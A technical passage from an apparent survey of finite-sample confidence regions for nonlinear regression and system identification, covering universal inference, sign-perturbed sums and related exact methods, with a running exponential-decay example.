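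These regions take much more work to compute than an ellipsoid. Furlan and Mortarino used a grid of 12,190,801 points for a model with three parameters. Kubáček and Tesaříková call the exact calculation tedious and look for conditions under which an ellipsoid is good enough. They expand the model around a reference value θ₀ and calculate how far θ* can be from θ₀ before the coverage of a 95% ellipsoid might drop below 90%. In a Michaelis–Menten example with five measurements, the permitted distance was about 1.4 times the ellipsoid's radius. This would be a usable finite-sample bound if θ* were already known to be that close to θ₀, but the proof treats the model as exactly quadratic.

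### Simulating the test at each candidate

When no formula gives the distribution of a test statistic, a test based on simulation can still be exact. For each candidate θ, the analyst adds M independent sets of simulated noise to the predictions f(x_t; θ), then computes the statistic for the real dataset and the M simulated ones. When θ = θ*, the M + 1 datasets are independent and have the same distribution, so the real statistic is equally likely to have any rank. With M = 99, a test that rejects θ when the real statistic is among the ten largest therefore rejects θ* with probability exactly 10%, provided that ties are broken at random. More simulations make the result less random, but 99 are enough for the probability to be exactly 10%.

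The parametric bootstrap simulates data from θ̂ and applies the resulting threshold to every candidate θ. Simulating from each candidate instead removes the threshold's dependence on θ̂, so the test based on the likelihood-ratio statistic S(θ) − S(θ̂) is exact at every θ. This takes a lot of computation because each simulated dataset needs its own fit. With 99 simulations per candidate, a grid of 10,000 candidates requires about a million fits.

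Unknown noise variance complicates the method because, in a nonlinear model, the distribution of the likelihood-ratio statistic generally depends on σ, even after scaling. To guarantee coverage, the analyst must keep θ if the test accepts it for at least one possible σ. A numerical search over σ can wrongly exclude θ* if it misses the values for which the test accepts θ*.

The search over σ can be limited without losing the guarantee. For each θ, the analyst uses the chi-squared distribution to compute a 99% interval for σ from S(θ), then tests θ at the 9% level for only the σ values in that interval. The total error is at most 1% + 9% = 10%. In the decay example, a candidate with S(θ) = 0.64 gives an interval for σ of about 0.081 to 0.129. The same worst-case rule applies to an interval for b alone, with a as the nuisance parameter.

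### Exact distributions of the estimate

For some models, a formula for the distribution of θ̂ makes simulation unnecessary. Suppose there is one parameter, σ is known, and S falls to a single minimum and then rises. As in the HulC argument for b̂, the sign of the slope of S at any value c determines whether θ̂ is above c. With Gaussian noise this slope is Gaussian too, so

P(θ̂ ≤ c) = Φ( Σ (f(x_t; c) − f(x_t; θ*))·f′(x_t; c) / (σ·√Σ f′(x_t; c)²) ),

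where f′ is the derivative of f with respect to the parameter. This formula involves no linear approximation. To build a 90% interval, the analyst puts each candidate in place of θ* and the observed estimate in place of c, and keeps the candidate if the result is between 0.05 and 0.95.

In *Exact and Approximate Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Regression* (2017), Demidenko derives the exact density for one-parameter models and extends it to models with one nonlinear parameter and any number of linear ones, such as the decay model. For one special model, the density matches Fieller's 1932 distribution for a ratio of two Gaussian variables. With several nonlinear parameters, Demidenko offers only approximations, and names missing or multiple least-squares solutions as major causes of error. Pazman (1988), in *Distribution of the Weighted L.S. Estimates in Nonlinear Models with Symmetrical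 Errors*, also approximates the small-sample density, for a wider class of noise distributions, and evaluates the difference from the true density.

Pazman's later work gives a joint region that is nearly exact for models whose surface of predictions can be flattened without stretching. These include every one-parameter model, the Michaelis–Menten model, and the decay model for nonzero a. The decay model qualifies because changing a moves the predictions along a straight line through the origin, so the surface is part of a cone.

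To test θ, Pazman projects the difference between the curve for θ and the fitted curve onto the tangent plane at θ̂, and requires the squared length of the projection to be at most σ²·χ²_p(1 − α). A second condition requires the two curves to be closer than the surface's radius of curvature, which excludes the distant false matches. The region is exact if we neglect the small probability that the true curve lies beyond that limit. In the decay example, the radius of curvature is about 9.4 near θ*, while the fitted curve is typically about 0.14 from the true one, so neglecting this probability seems harmless. A strict guarantee would still need to add an upper bound on this probability to α. The search for θ̂ must also find the global minimum.

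### Universal inference

A more general method needs neither special geometry nor a global minimum. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, construct a finite-sample region for any model with a computable likelihood. The analyst randomly splits the data into two parts, fits θ̂₁ to one of them, and uses the other, the held-out part, to compute the likelihood L₀. The region contains every θ for which

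T(θ) = L₀(θ̂₁)/L₀(θ) ≤ 1/α.

To prove its coverage, first replace θ̂₁ with a fixed value ψ. If p_θ is the density of the held-out data under θ, then

E[L₀(ψ)/L₀(θ*)] = ∫ (p_ψ(y)/p_θ*(y))·p_θ*(y) dy ≤ ∫ p_ψ(y) dy = 1.

The estimate θ̂₁ depends only on the other part of the data, so it can be treated as fixed when taking expectations over the held-out data. T(θ*) therefore has an expected value of at most 1. Since T(θ*) is also non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds 1/α with probability at most α. The region misses θ* only when this happens, so its coverage is at least 1 − α.

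Wasserman and colleagues require only that the analyst can compute the likelihood of one part of the data given the other, so the data need not be identically distributed. This likelihood is easy to compute in a regression with fixed inputs and independent noise. θ̂₁ can be any estimate, so if the fit stops at a poor local minimum, the region gets larger but keeps its guarantee.

For Gaussian noise with known variance, L₀(θ) is proportional to exp(−RSS(θ)/(2σ²)), where RSS is the sum of squared residuals on the held-out part. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

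RSS(θ) ≤ RSS(θ̂₁) + 2σ²·log(1/α).

If σ is unknown, the analyst estimates it from the first part as σ̂₁ and, for each θ, uses the σ that maximises the held-out likelihood. With m held-out points, the region becomes

RSS(θ) ≤ m·σ̂₁²·exp( RSS(θ̂₁)/(m·σ̂₁²) − 1 + (2/m)·log(1/α) ).

In the decay example with 32 held-out points, this region contains every pair (a, b) whose held-out sum of squares is within about 15% of RSS(θ̂₁), if σ̂₁² is close to RSS(θ̂₁)/m. Like the likelihood-ratio region, it limits the sum of squares directly, so a badly fitting point cannot enter the region just by being stationary.

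### The cost of splitting

At the 90% level, 2·log(1/α) is 4.605, which is exactly the chi-squared threshold for two parameters. In the decay example, both the universal region and the likelihood-ratio region with known σ therefore allow the sum of squares to exceed its reference value by 0.046. The universal region is still larger, partly because it uses only the held-out half of the data. Half the data contain half the information, so the same increase in the sum of squares corresponds to a larger change in the parameters. The reference value RSS(θ̂₁) is also above the held-out minimum, by about 0.04 on average, because θ̂₁ was not fitted to the held-out data.

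Dunn, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian universal likelihood ratio testing*, measured the combined cost for the mean of Gaussian data, where the classical region is exact and gives a fair comparison. For d parameters and equal halves, the expected squared radius of the universal region, divided by that of the classical region, is

(4·log(1/α) + 4d)/χ²_d(1 − α).

With d = 2 and α = 0.1 this is 3.74, so the universal region is about 1.9 times as wide. It is also very conservative in this setting, missing the true mean in only about 0.7% of datasets when the nominal level permits 10%.

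Averaging over many splits reduces the cost. Each split gives a T(θ*) with an expected value of at most 1, and so does their average, however strongly the splits depend on each other. The analyst can therefore keep every θ whose average T(θ) is at most 1/α. Dunn and colleagues derive an approximation to the resulting region for large samples. Their formulas give these widths at the 90% level, relative to the exact classical region:

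| Parameters | One split | Many splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

As the number of parameters grows further, the ratios approach 2 and about 1.24. Small differences in width can mean large differences in volume. With ten parameters, the region from many splits has about six times the volume of the classical region, and the region from a single split has more than 250 times the classical volume.

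The decay model is close to linear at the original noise level, so these ratios should apply reasonably well. The 90% half-width for b would rise from 0.014 to about 0.027 with one split and 0.021 with many. For regions centred on the true values, the highest predicted output at ten seconds would rise from 0.303 to about 0.34 with one split and 0.32 with many. A verifier could no longer certify a limit of 0.31, but could certify 0.35 with a finite-sample guarantee.

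At this sample size, the single-split region and the crude chi-squared region are both about 1.9 times as wide as the likelihood-ratio region in a typical dataset. Universal inference improves on the chi-squared region with more data. Wasserman and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, their region shrinks at the optimal rate of n^(−1/2).

### Reducing the cost

Changing the proportion of held-out data helps only a little. For two parameters at 90% confidence, Dunn and colleagues' formula gives an optimum of about 65% held out, which makes the region about 4% narrower than an equal split does. Cross-fitting, where the analyst swaps the two halves and averages the two values of T(θ), takes less computation than using many splits. Dunn and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data with equal halves, the cross-fit region never has a larger volume than the single-split one.

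Cross-fitting can matter much more in other models. For data distributed uniformly between 0 and θ, Wasserman and colleagues show that if θ̂₁ is the largest observation in its half of the data, the single-split region is infinite in half of all datasets. This happens whenever the held-out half contains a larger observation, because L₀(θ̂₁) is then zero. Cross-fitting gives a finite interval whose length shrinks at the optimal rate, although splitting the data still makes it longer than the standard interval by a constant factor.

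Wasserman and colleagues also describe a region that does not require splitting the data. It replaces L₀(θ̂₁) with the average of the full-data likelihood over a prior distribution, and compares this average with the full-data likelihood at θ. The coverage guarantee holds for any prior chosen in advance, but a vague prior makes the region large. With a uniform prior over the square where a and b lie between 0 and 5, the decay region would be about 2.3 times as wide as the likelihood-ratio region, and wider than the region from a single split. A prior concentrated near the true values would give a smaller region.

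If only b matters, the analyst can refit a on the held-out data at each b and apply the same threshold. *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024), a survey of nuisance-parameter methods, describes this method with many splits and notes that the likelihoods can require a lot of computation. The threshold stays at 4.605, whereas it drops to 2.71 for the ordinary profile likelihood. With one split, the interval for b is therefore about 2.5 times as wide as the profile interval.

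*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes sharper versions of Markov's inequality that give more power. One version multiplies the limit 1/α by a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability of excluding θ* is then the expected value of min(1, α·T(θ*)), which is still at most α. In the decay example, this lowers the average allowance from 0.046 to 0.026. The analyst has to accept the first U drawn, and the region may be empty. Another version applies to repeated random splits and excludes θ if the running average of T(θ) exceeds 1/α after any number of splits. The book also mentions Tse and Davison's approaches to improving power when there are many nuisance parameters, but these are asymptotic.

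### How much of the noise distribution must be right?

*Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) emphasises that the original guarantee requires a correctly specified model, which in regression includes both the curve and the noise distribution. Wasserman and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds if the analyst raises the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise, this has the same effect as overstating the variance, so the guarantee requires only an upper bound on σ.

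The Gaussian formula with known σ is valid for some other noise distributions too. If δ_t is the difference between the predictions of θ̂₁ and θ* at a held-out point, then

T(θ*) = exp( Σ (2w_t·δ_t − δ_t²)/(2σ²) ).

Its expected value is at most 1 whenever the noise values are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that E[exp(λw_t)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. Sub-Gaussian noise includes any mean-zero noise that always lies between −σ and σ. Its variance can change from one measurement to the next, which the F-based regions do not allow. Heavy-tailed noise violates the inequality for every σ, so the proof gives no guarantee for it.

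## Which regions are guaranteed when only a symmetry of the noise is known?

An analyst who doesn't know the noise distribution may still know that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely, or that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Either symmetry is enough to build a region with exact coverage at every sample size. For each candidate θ, the analyst applies transformations to the residuals that would leave the noise distribution unchanged, such as random sign flips, and checks whether the real residuals stand out from the transformed copies. At the true parameter value θ* the residuals are the noise, so they stand out only by chance, with a probability the analyst chooses. Methods that do this are called data-perturbation methods.

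### Why the coverage is exact

Suppose the noise values are independent and symmetric about zero. The analyst first draws m − 1 patterns of n random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each candidate θ, they compute a statistic T from the residuals, and again for each sign pattern with the residuals multiplied by those signs. They rank the m values, breaking ties at random, and keep θ unless the original value is among the q largest. With m = 20 and q = 1, the region contains every θ whose original value is not the largest of the 20.

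Csáji, Campi and Weyer (2015) prove in *Sign-Perturbed Sums* that the coverage is exactly 1 − q/m. If the magnitudes of the noise values are held fixed, their signs are independent fair coin flips, because the noise is symmetric and independent. Multiplying these signs by a random sign pattern gives a new set of fair coin flips, independent of the first. At θ*, the original noise and its m − 1 copies therefore have the same magnitudes and m independent sets of random signs. The m values of T are then independent and identically distributed, so the original is equally likely to take any rank and is among the q largest with probability q/m. This probability is the same for all magnitudes, so it also holds when the magnitudes are random.

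The test resembles the simulation test for a known noise distribution, but it reuses the residuals from the data, so the analyst doesn't need to know σ or the shape of the distribution. The noise variance can change from one measurement to the next or be infinite.

Kolumbán, Vajk and Schoukens (2014) show in *Perturbed Datasets Methods for Hypothesis Testing and Structure of Corresponding Confidence Sets* that the argument also works for other symmetries. If the noise values are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, the analyst can permute the residuals instead of flipping their signs. Independent and identically distributed noise is exchangeable even if it is skewed. The same proof works because a fixed permutation followed by a uniformly random one is still uniformly random.

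The proof places no conditions on T, and *Finite-Sample System Identification*, by Carè, Csáji and colleagues, presents this freedom as the basis of the whole family of methods. It also means that a region can have exact coverage and still be useless. This happens with a seemingly natural choice of T, the sum of squared residuals, because neither sign flips nor permutations change it. All m values would tie at every θ, and a single random tie-break would decide the result for the entire parameter space. The region would then be the whole space with probability 1 − q/m and empty otherwise, like the rule in the first section that ignores the data.

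### Correlation regions for nonlinear systems

Campi and Weyer introduced an early method of this kind for dynamical systems in 2005, building on work by Hartigan from 1969 and 1970. They called it LSCR, for "leave-out sign-dominant correlation regions". In *Parameter identification for nonlinear systems* (2007), Dalai, Weyer and Campi extended it from linear to nonlinear systems.

The first step is to invert the model, which means computing the noise sequence w_t(θ) that would have produced the measured output if θ were the true parameter. For the models considered so far, this sequence is the residual, but the two can differ. In the system y_t = θ·y_{t−1} + y_{t−1}·w_t, the error of the best prediction is y_{t−1}·w_t, which is not an independent sequence. Dividing it by y_{t−1} recovers the noise.

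Next, the analyst multiplies nearby values of w_t(θ) together, for example w_t(θ)·w_{t+1}(θ) or w_t(θ)²·w_{t+1}(θ). At least one factor must have an odd power, so that each product is symmetric about zero at θ*. The analyst averages the products over M − 1 different subsets of the time points and keeps θ if at least q of the averages are positive and at least q are negative. At a wrong θ, the products tend to have a nonzero mean, and with enough data nearly all the averages have the same sign.

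The subsets, together with the empty set, must form a group, meaning that if two subsets belong to the collection, so does the set of points in exactly one of them. For example, the empty set, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} form a group with M = 4. Dalai and colleagues prove that subtracting any one subset's sum from all M sums leaves their joint distribution unchanged, apart from their order. Every sum, including the empty set's sum, which is always zero, is therefore equally likely to have any rank. The region misses θ* only when zero is among the q lowest or q highest of the M sums, so its coverage is exactly 1 − 2q/M.

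Dalai and colleagues show how much the choice of product matters with the system

y_t = θ(y²_{t−1} − 1) + w_t,

where θ* = 0 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The product w_t(θ)·w_{t+1}(θ) has mean zero for every θ, so a region based on it never shrinks around θ*, however much data there is. The third-order product w_t(θ)²·w_{t+1}(θ) has mean −2θ, which is zero only at θ*. With N = 1,000 products, M = 256 and q = 12, the region was the interval from −0.05 to 0.03. Both products give the same coverage, 1 − 24/256 ≈ 90.6%.

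A second example was y_t = θ·y_{t−2}·w_{t−1} + w_t, with θ* = 0.2. Whatever the true value is, θ = 0 passes every second-order test and all but one third-order test. Dalai and colleagues used that one, based on the product w_t(θ)·w_{t+1}(θ)·w_{t+2}(θ), and obtained a 90% region from 0.11 to 0.21. They found the product by analysing the system by hand, and offer no general guidelines for choosing such products.

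A model with several parameters usually needs several products. The analyst builds a region from each and intersects the h regions, which gives coverage of at least 1 − 2hq/M. With h = 2, M = 256 and q = 12, this guarantees only 81%, and the analyst would have to reduce q to 6 to get back to 90.6%. The actual coverage can be higher than the bound, because the regions may miss θ* in the same datasets. To avoid this loss, Carè and colleagues' overview proposes putting the h correlation sums into one vector and ranking its length against the lengths of sign-flipped copies.

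Dalai and colleagues also prove that any fixed θ other than θ* eventually leaves the region permanently, with probability 1. This result requires identically distributed noise, products with finite means, and θ* to be the only value at which all those means are zero. The coverage guarantee requires none of these conditions.

### Sign-Perturbed Sums

LSCR regions don't always contain the least-squares estimate. Sign-Perturbed Sums (SPS) fixes this and has exact coverage for any number of parameters. In a linear model with predictions φ_tᵀθ, least squares chooses the θ at which Σφ_t·ε_t(θ) = 0. SPS measures how far a candidate is from satisfying this equation. With R = (1/n)Σφ_tφ_tᵀ, it compares the squared lengths of

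S₀(θ) = R^(−1/2)·(1/n)·Σφ_t·ε_t(θ) and S_i(θ) = R^(−1/2)·(1/n)·Σα_{i,t}·φ_t·ε_t(θ),

where the α_{i,t} are random signs. At the least-squares estimate S₀ is zero, so the region contains the estimate, except in the rare case where ties make it empty. Far from the estimate, the terms in S₀ add up while those in S_i partly cancel, so the original ranks highest and the test rejects θ. Csáji and colleagues prove that the region is star convex: it contains the whole straight line from the estimate to any of its points. It therefore has no separate pieces.

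Assuming only that the noise is symmetric enlarges the confidence region surprisingly little. Csáji and colleagues compared SPS with the exact F-based ellipse for a two-parameter model with Gaussian noise. On average, the 95% SPS region had 20% more area with 25 data points and 6% more with 200, which makes it about 10% and 3% wider. By comparison, universal inference with a single split made the 90% region about 90% wider for two parameters, and it also required more knowledge of the noise.

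The number of copies affects the size of the region but not its coverage. With 25 data points and Laplace noise, the average area of a 95% region was 0.104 for m = 20, 0.081 for m = 100 and 0.078 for m = 600. Two analysts with the same data will get slightly different regions because their random signs differ. The 95% probability is taken over both the data and the signs, so an analyst who redraws the signs until the region is small enough to certify a system loses the guarantee.

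### Unlucky signs and unbounded regions

Even in a well-identified linear model, an SPS region can be unbounded. Carè, in *A simple condition for the boundedness of Sign-Perturbed-Sums (SPS) confidence regions*, traces this to the sign patterns. If a pattern flips nearly all of the data points or hardly any, the sign-perturbed copy is too similar to the original for SPS to rule out distant parameter values. A copy doesn't cause this problem if the flipped points and the unflipped points could each identify all the parameters on their own.

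With ten data points, three parameters, m = 5 and q = 1, more than a third of the regions are unbounded. Using m = 500 and q = 100 at the same 80% level reduces the probability of an unbounded region to less than 3 × 10⁻⁹. These unbounded regions come from the random signs, so more copies can remove them, unlike those that Dufour's theorem requires when the data contain almost no information about a parameter.

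Forcing every pattern to contain both signs at chosen positions can break the coverage guarantee. For example, if there are two measurements and every pattern flips only the second, all the copies are identical. With m = 3 and q = 1, the region then misses θ* half of the time instead of a third. Carè gives two variants that ensure bounded regions and keep exact coverage. Both flip signs in blocks of consecutive points. One uses every possible block pattern once, and the other draws patterns at random without repeats, treating a pattern and its opposite as the same.

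### Regions for systems with feedback from past outputs

Many dynamical models predict the next output from earlier outputs as well as inputs, so φ_t contains past noise. Flipping the signs of the residuals without changing φ_t would then give the copies a different distribution from the original, even at θ*.

*Signed-Perturbed Sums Estimation of ARX Systems* (Carè, Weyer and colleagues, 2024) solves this by generating a new output record for every copy. ARX models are linear models of this type with one noise term per step. For a candidate θ, the analyst recovers the noise, flips its signs, and runs the model from the same starting point with the same inputs. The new outputs replace the measured ones in φ_t. At θ*, each new record has the same distribution as the real one, so the coverage is again exactly 1 − q/m.

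The theorem requires the noise to be jointly symmetric, meaning that flipping the signs of any of the errors leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is weaker than independence, since large errors may tend to follow large errors as long as their signs remain unpredictable. In an example with 40 data points and Laplace noise, the SPS region was similar in size and shape to the asymptotic ellipse.

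Carè, Weyer and colleagues also prove that the region eventually fits inside any ball around θ*, however small. This result requires stronger assumptions, including independent noise with limits on its large values, inputs that vary enough, and a closed and bounded set of candidates for which the model is uniformly stable. If the noise is also identically distributed, the region eventually fits inside an ellipsoid only marginally larger than the classical one as both n and m grow. Weyer, Campi and Csáji (2017) had proved the corresponding result for linear regression.

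Csáji, Campi and Weyer (2012), in *Sign-Perturbed Sums (SPS)*, had already described exact regions for general linear dynamical systems. These include output-error models, whose predictions are nonlinear in the parameters, and for such models the region can split into separate pieces. Kolumbán and colleagues demonstrated this with seven measurements of a system's response to a step input. The 50% region had one piece around the estimate and another around a point where the sum of squares only levels off. Any test based on the gradient accepts such a point because the gradient is zero there, but the models in this second piece had nothing to do with the true one.

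### Bounds on the size

Theorems on size at a given n need more assumptions than theorems on coverage. Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024), in *Sample Complexity of the Sign-Perturbed Sums Identification Method*, considered the simplest model, a constant plus noise. If the noise is also sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the probability that the interval contains any value at least ε away from θ* is at most

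4(m − q)·(½ + ½·exp(−ε²/(2σ²)))^(n−1).

With 64 points, σ = 0.1, m = 20 and q = 1, the whole interval lies within 0.070 of θ* with probability at least 95%. The corresponding distance for the classical interval with known σ is 0.049, so the bound is tight enough to be informative. The bound assumes that every sign pattern flips the second point but not the first, which rules out unbounded intervals.

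In their study of confidence ellipsoids, Szentpéteri and Csáji prove that when there are several parameters, SPS regions and ellipsoids that enclose them shrink at the optimal rate of n^(−1/2). The constants depend on σ and on how evenly the inputs spread information over the data points. An analyst can compute a region without knowing these constants, and needs them only to predict its size before collecting data.

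For permutations, *Finite-Sample Identification of Linear Regression Models with Residual-Permuted Sums* (Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2024) similarly proves exact coverage for independent and identically distributed noise, and shows that the regions shrink around θ*. But a permutation test can't bound an unknown constant offset in the model, because permuting residuals does not change their sum, and noise with an unknown mean cannot be distinguished from an offset.

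### Two methods for separable nonlinear models

In 2026, Szentpéteri, Kovács and Csáji extended these ideas to separable nonlinear models, y_t = Σγ_i·φ_i(β, x_t) + w_t, in which γ enters linearly and β nonlinearly. The decay model has this form, with γ = a and β = b. Their two methods give joint confidence regions for γ and β with exact coverage.

The first is Residual-Perturbed Gradient (RPG), which replaces φ_t in SPS with the derivatives of the predictions at θ. Its statistic is

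T = (1/n)·ε(θ)ᵀP(θ)ε(θ),

where P(θ) projects onto the tangent plane at θ. This is the numerator of the lack-of-fit test for Gaussian noise, divided by n. Flips and permutations leave the total length of the residual vector unchanged, so ranking T gives the same result as ranking the F ratio. RPG is therefore the lack-of-fit region with its threshold taken from the perturbed residuals instead of the F distribution. It needs no refitting, which makes it fast.

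RPG also has the same defect as the lack-of-fit region, because T is zero at every stationary point of the sum of squares. Szentpéteri and colleagues illustrate this by fitting the curve γ·sin(βx)/(βx) to 72 points with Gaussian noise. At the 50% level, RPG produced a separate region around stationary points that were not the global minimum.

In the decay example, the extra values can again include the spike at t = 0 that a very large b produces. The tangent plane at the spike involves only the first two predictions, and sign flips do not change the squares of the first two residuals. The original and its sign-flipped copies therefore almost tie, even if the spike fits badly, and tiny differences decide the ranking. If a is slightly below the first measurement, about one copy in eight exceeds the original, so a 90% region built from many copies contains the spike however large b is.

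Extra pieces can't cause a false certificate, but they can prevent a verifier from certifying a safe system. These spikes vanish long before ten seconds, so they don't affect an upper limit on the output at that time. If the output had to stay above 0.2 instead, they would prevent certification, even though the true output is 0.271.

The second method, Global-Fit-Gap (GFG), avoids this defect by refitting the model. For each candidate θ, the analyst does the following:

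1. Compute the residuals at θ, and flip or permute them to make m − 1 copies.
2. Add each copy to the predictions at θ, which gives m − 1 artificial datasets.
3. Fit the whole model to the real dataset and to each artificial one.
4. For every dataset, compute the gap between the sum of squares at θ and the sum of squares at the best fit.
5. Reject θ if the real dataset's gap is among the q largest.

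The real dataset's gap is S(θ) − S(θ̂), the likelihood-ratio statistic for Gaussian noise. GFG keeps this usual statistic but replaces Wilks's approximate threshold with one that is exact under the symmetry assumption. It also avoids the search over σ that the simulation test needed. The sum of squares at θ is the same for all m datasets, so their gaps differ only through the best fits. The test rejects θ when the model fits the real data much better than it fits the artificial datasets.

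This removes the spike in the decay example. Refitting the real data reduces the sum of squares by about 90, whereas no decay curve can fit a long series of random signs nearly as well. In the 72-point example, GFG likewise produced no extra regions. The drawback is computing time, since testing a grid of 10,000 candidates with m = 10 takes about 90,000 fits.

Kolumbán and colleagues suggested a similar test in 2014, based on the distance between θ and each refitted estimate. In linear regression, the test gives the same region as one based on the gradient, but in nonlinear models the two regions differ.

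### How the two methods performed

Szentpéteri and colleagues checked the coverage on a dynamical model with one nonlinear parameter, which sets how quickly the response to an input fades, and two linear ones. Each dataset had 250 points. The noise came from a Pareto distribution with infinite variance, and it was always at least 1 and averaged 3, so it was far from symmetric about zero. They therefore used permutations. In 10,000 trials at each level, they found:

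| Copies including the original (m) | Nominal level | RPG coverage | GFG coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 80% | 79.9% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 95% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 98% | 97.9% | 98.2% |

Every difference from the nominal level is within simulation error. The theorem already guarantees these results, so the experiment mainly confirms that the programs work. The usual asymptotic ellipsoid has no guarantee here even in the limit, because the standard central limit theorem requires finite variance.

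There is less evidence about size. In one dataset from this experiment, the two 90% regions had similar shapes and sizes in a two-dimensional slice. In another example, with nine parameters and only 35 points, GFG was more concentrated around the fitted curve. However, Szentpéteri and colleagues tested only candidates between the true and estimated values in that example, so they would have missed any distant pieces of the regions. They do not prove how fast either region shrinks.

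The decay model is nearly linear at the original noise level, so the linear results suggest that the main piece of a GFG region built from many copies should be roughly 3% to 10% wider than the ellipse. If this piece is centred on the true values, its highest predicted output at ten seconds would be about 0.305, compared with 0.303 for the ellipse and 0.34 for universal inference with one split. A verifier could then certify the limit of 0.31 with a finite-sample guarantee, provided the GFG region has no other pieces where the predicted output exceeds that limit.

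This advantage depends on a being well away from zero. Szentpéteri and colleagues assume that the derivatives with respect to the parameters are linearly independent at every parameter value, and say this keeps the regions bounded under suitable conditions on the perturbations. But the assumption fails when all the linear parameters are zero, because the nonlinear ones then have no effect. Coverage is unaffected as long as the assumption holds at θ*. Boundedness is not guaranteed, because by Dufour's theorem, no valid region for b is always bounded if a can be arbitrarily close to zero.

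### What if the optimiser finds only a local minimum?

Szentpéteri and colleagues define GFG using global minima, which a numerical optimiser may fail to find. None of the published proofs covers this case explicitly, but by the ranking argument the coverage seems to hold if the optimiser treats all m datasets the same way. A deterministic solver always returns the same answer for the same dataset and candidate, so at θ* the gap is a fixed function of the noise, applied once to the real noise and once to each copy. The proof works for any such function, so the rank is still uniform even if every fit stops at a poor local minimum.

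Ordinary programming shortcuts can break this condition. If the analyst fits the real data once from many starting points but fits each artificial dataset from a single start, the real dataset's gap will tend to be too large compared with the others, and the test will reject θ* too often. Starting every search from θ̂ is also unsafe, because θ̂ is already the best fit to the real data but not to the artificial datasets. Starting every search from the candidate θ is fine, provided the analyst also refits the real data for each candidate. Random starting points are acceptable if the analyst draws them in the same way for every dataset.

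If the optimizer instead finds the global minimum for the artificial datasets but not for the real one, the gap computed for the real dataset is too small, which can only raise the coverage.

The argument above establishes only the region's coverage, and poor fits can still make the region larger or leave spurious pieces in it. In their overview, Carè and colleagues describe whether an easily computed approximation could replace the exact estimator in such methods as an interesting open direction.

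### When the symmetry fails

Correlated noise invalidates the sign-flipping argument, because neighbouring errors then tend to have the same sign. Csáji and colleagues simulated Gaussian noise with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring values, using 200 points and a million runs. The nominal 95% SPS region covered the true parameters in 88.8% of runs, and the asymptotic ellipse covered them in 88.3%. A verifier using this SPS region would have a false-certificate bound of 11% instead of 5%.

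Giving each block of ten consecutive points the same random sign raised the coverage to 94.4%. When the noise is independent, flipping by blocks keeps the coverage exact and enlarges the region's area by only about 9%. It is therefore a sensible precaution against short-lived correlation, although the coverage is only approximate when the noise is correlated.

Skewed noise can make a region based on sign changes miss the true value far more often than its nominal level implies, even if the noise has zero mean. Suppose five measurements of a constant have independent errors that are −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1. In 59% of datasets all five errors are −1, and no choice of signs gives a total of larger magnitude. A nominal 90% region with m = 10 and q = 1 therefore misses the true constant in about 45% of all datasets. Using permutations instead of sign changes allows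 skewed noise but requires all the errors to have the same distribution, which fails if a sensor's noise grows over time. The analyst has to decide which symmetry is more believable for the instrument.

Some theory covers noise that is only approximately symmetric. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) discusses distribution-free conformal prediction methods whose guarantees weaken gradually as the symmetry becomes less exact. It suggests that similar guarantees may be possible for tests based on permutations and other transformations. A verifier could use such a result only if the analyst could also bound how far the real noise departs from symmetry.

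The methods also require the analyst to recover the noise from the data for each candidate θ. This is trivial when noise is just added to each measurement. In a dynamical system, unknown initial conditions can prevent the analyst from recovering the first few noise values. If one random disturbance drives the system and another affects the sensor, each measurement involves two unknown values, and the analyst can't separate them using the output record alone.

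Sometimes the engineer can randomise the input instead of making assumptions about the noise. Carè and colleagues' overview mentions methods that rely on a symmetry of the input rather than of the noise. Their guarantee depends on how the engineer generated the input, which is much easier to check than the distribution of the unseen noise.

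## Do error bounds and noise bounds give regions small enough to use?

An analyst who knows neither the noise distribution nor a symmetry may still know a limit on the size of the noise. The limit may apply to the tails, as it does for sub-Gaussian noise, or it may be a hard bound that no error exceeds. Either kind gives regions with finite-sample guarantees, but their sizes vary widely. In the decay example, one region for sub-Gaussian noise is about 1.5 times as wide as the likelihood-ratio region, and a more general one is about seven times as wide. A hard bound can give a much narrower region than any of these three, but setting the bound even 1% too low can drastically reduce the coverage.

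### Rates and regions

Researchers use "finite-sample guarantee" for two different results. One is a rate, a theorem stating that with probability at least 1 − δ the estimation error is at most

C·√((p + log(1/δ))/n)

for every n above some n₀. The other is a region that an analyst can compute from the data. If C or n₀ depends on unknown features of the system, the rate is true at finite sample sizes but doesn't give a region, so there is nothing to hand to a verifier.

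*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with random inputs, the least-squares error shrinks like 1/√T over T time steps for systems of the form x_{t+1} = Θ*φ(x_t, u_t) + w_t. The matrix Θ* is unknown and the features φ are known nonlinear functions, so the model is linear in its parameters. The theorem assumes that the system is stable, that the noise and inputs are bounded and not purely discrete, and that the features are analytic, meaning that each equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are all analytic.

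The bound depends on two constants, s and p. Whatever has happened so far, the next feature vector must have a component of at least s in any given direction with probability at least p. Musavi and colleagues prove that such constants exist but leave formulas for them to future work. For one output and two features, the best conceivable values would be p = 1 and s equal to the length of the longest possible feature vector. Even with these values, the theorem would require at least 134 time steps at 95% confidence, and its error bound at that point would be more than 100 times the classical one.

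The rate is still informative, because it shows that random inputs eventually identify these systems. That isn't true in general. One of Musavi and colleagues' counterexamples is

x_{t+1} = a·g(x_t − 4) + b·u_t + w_t,

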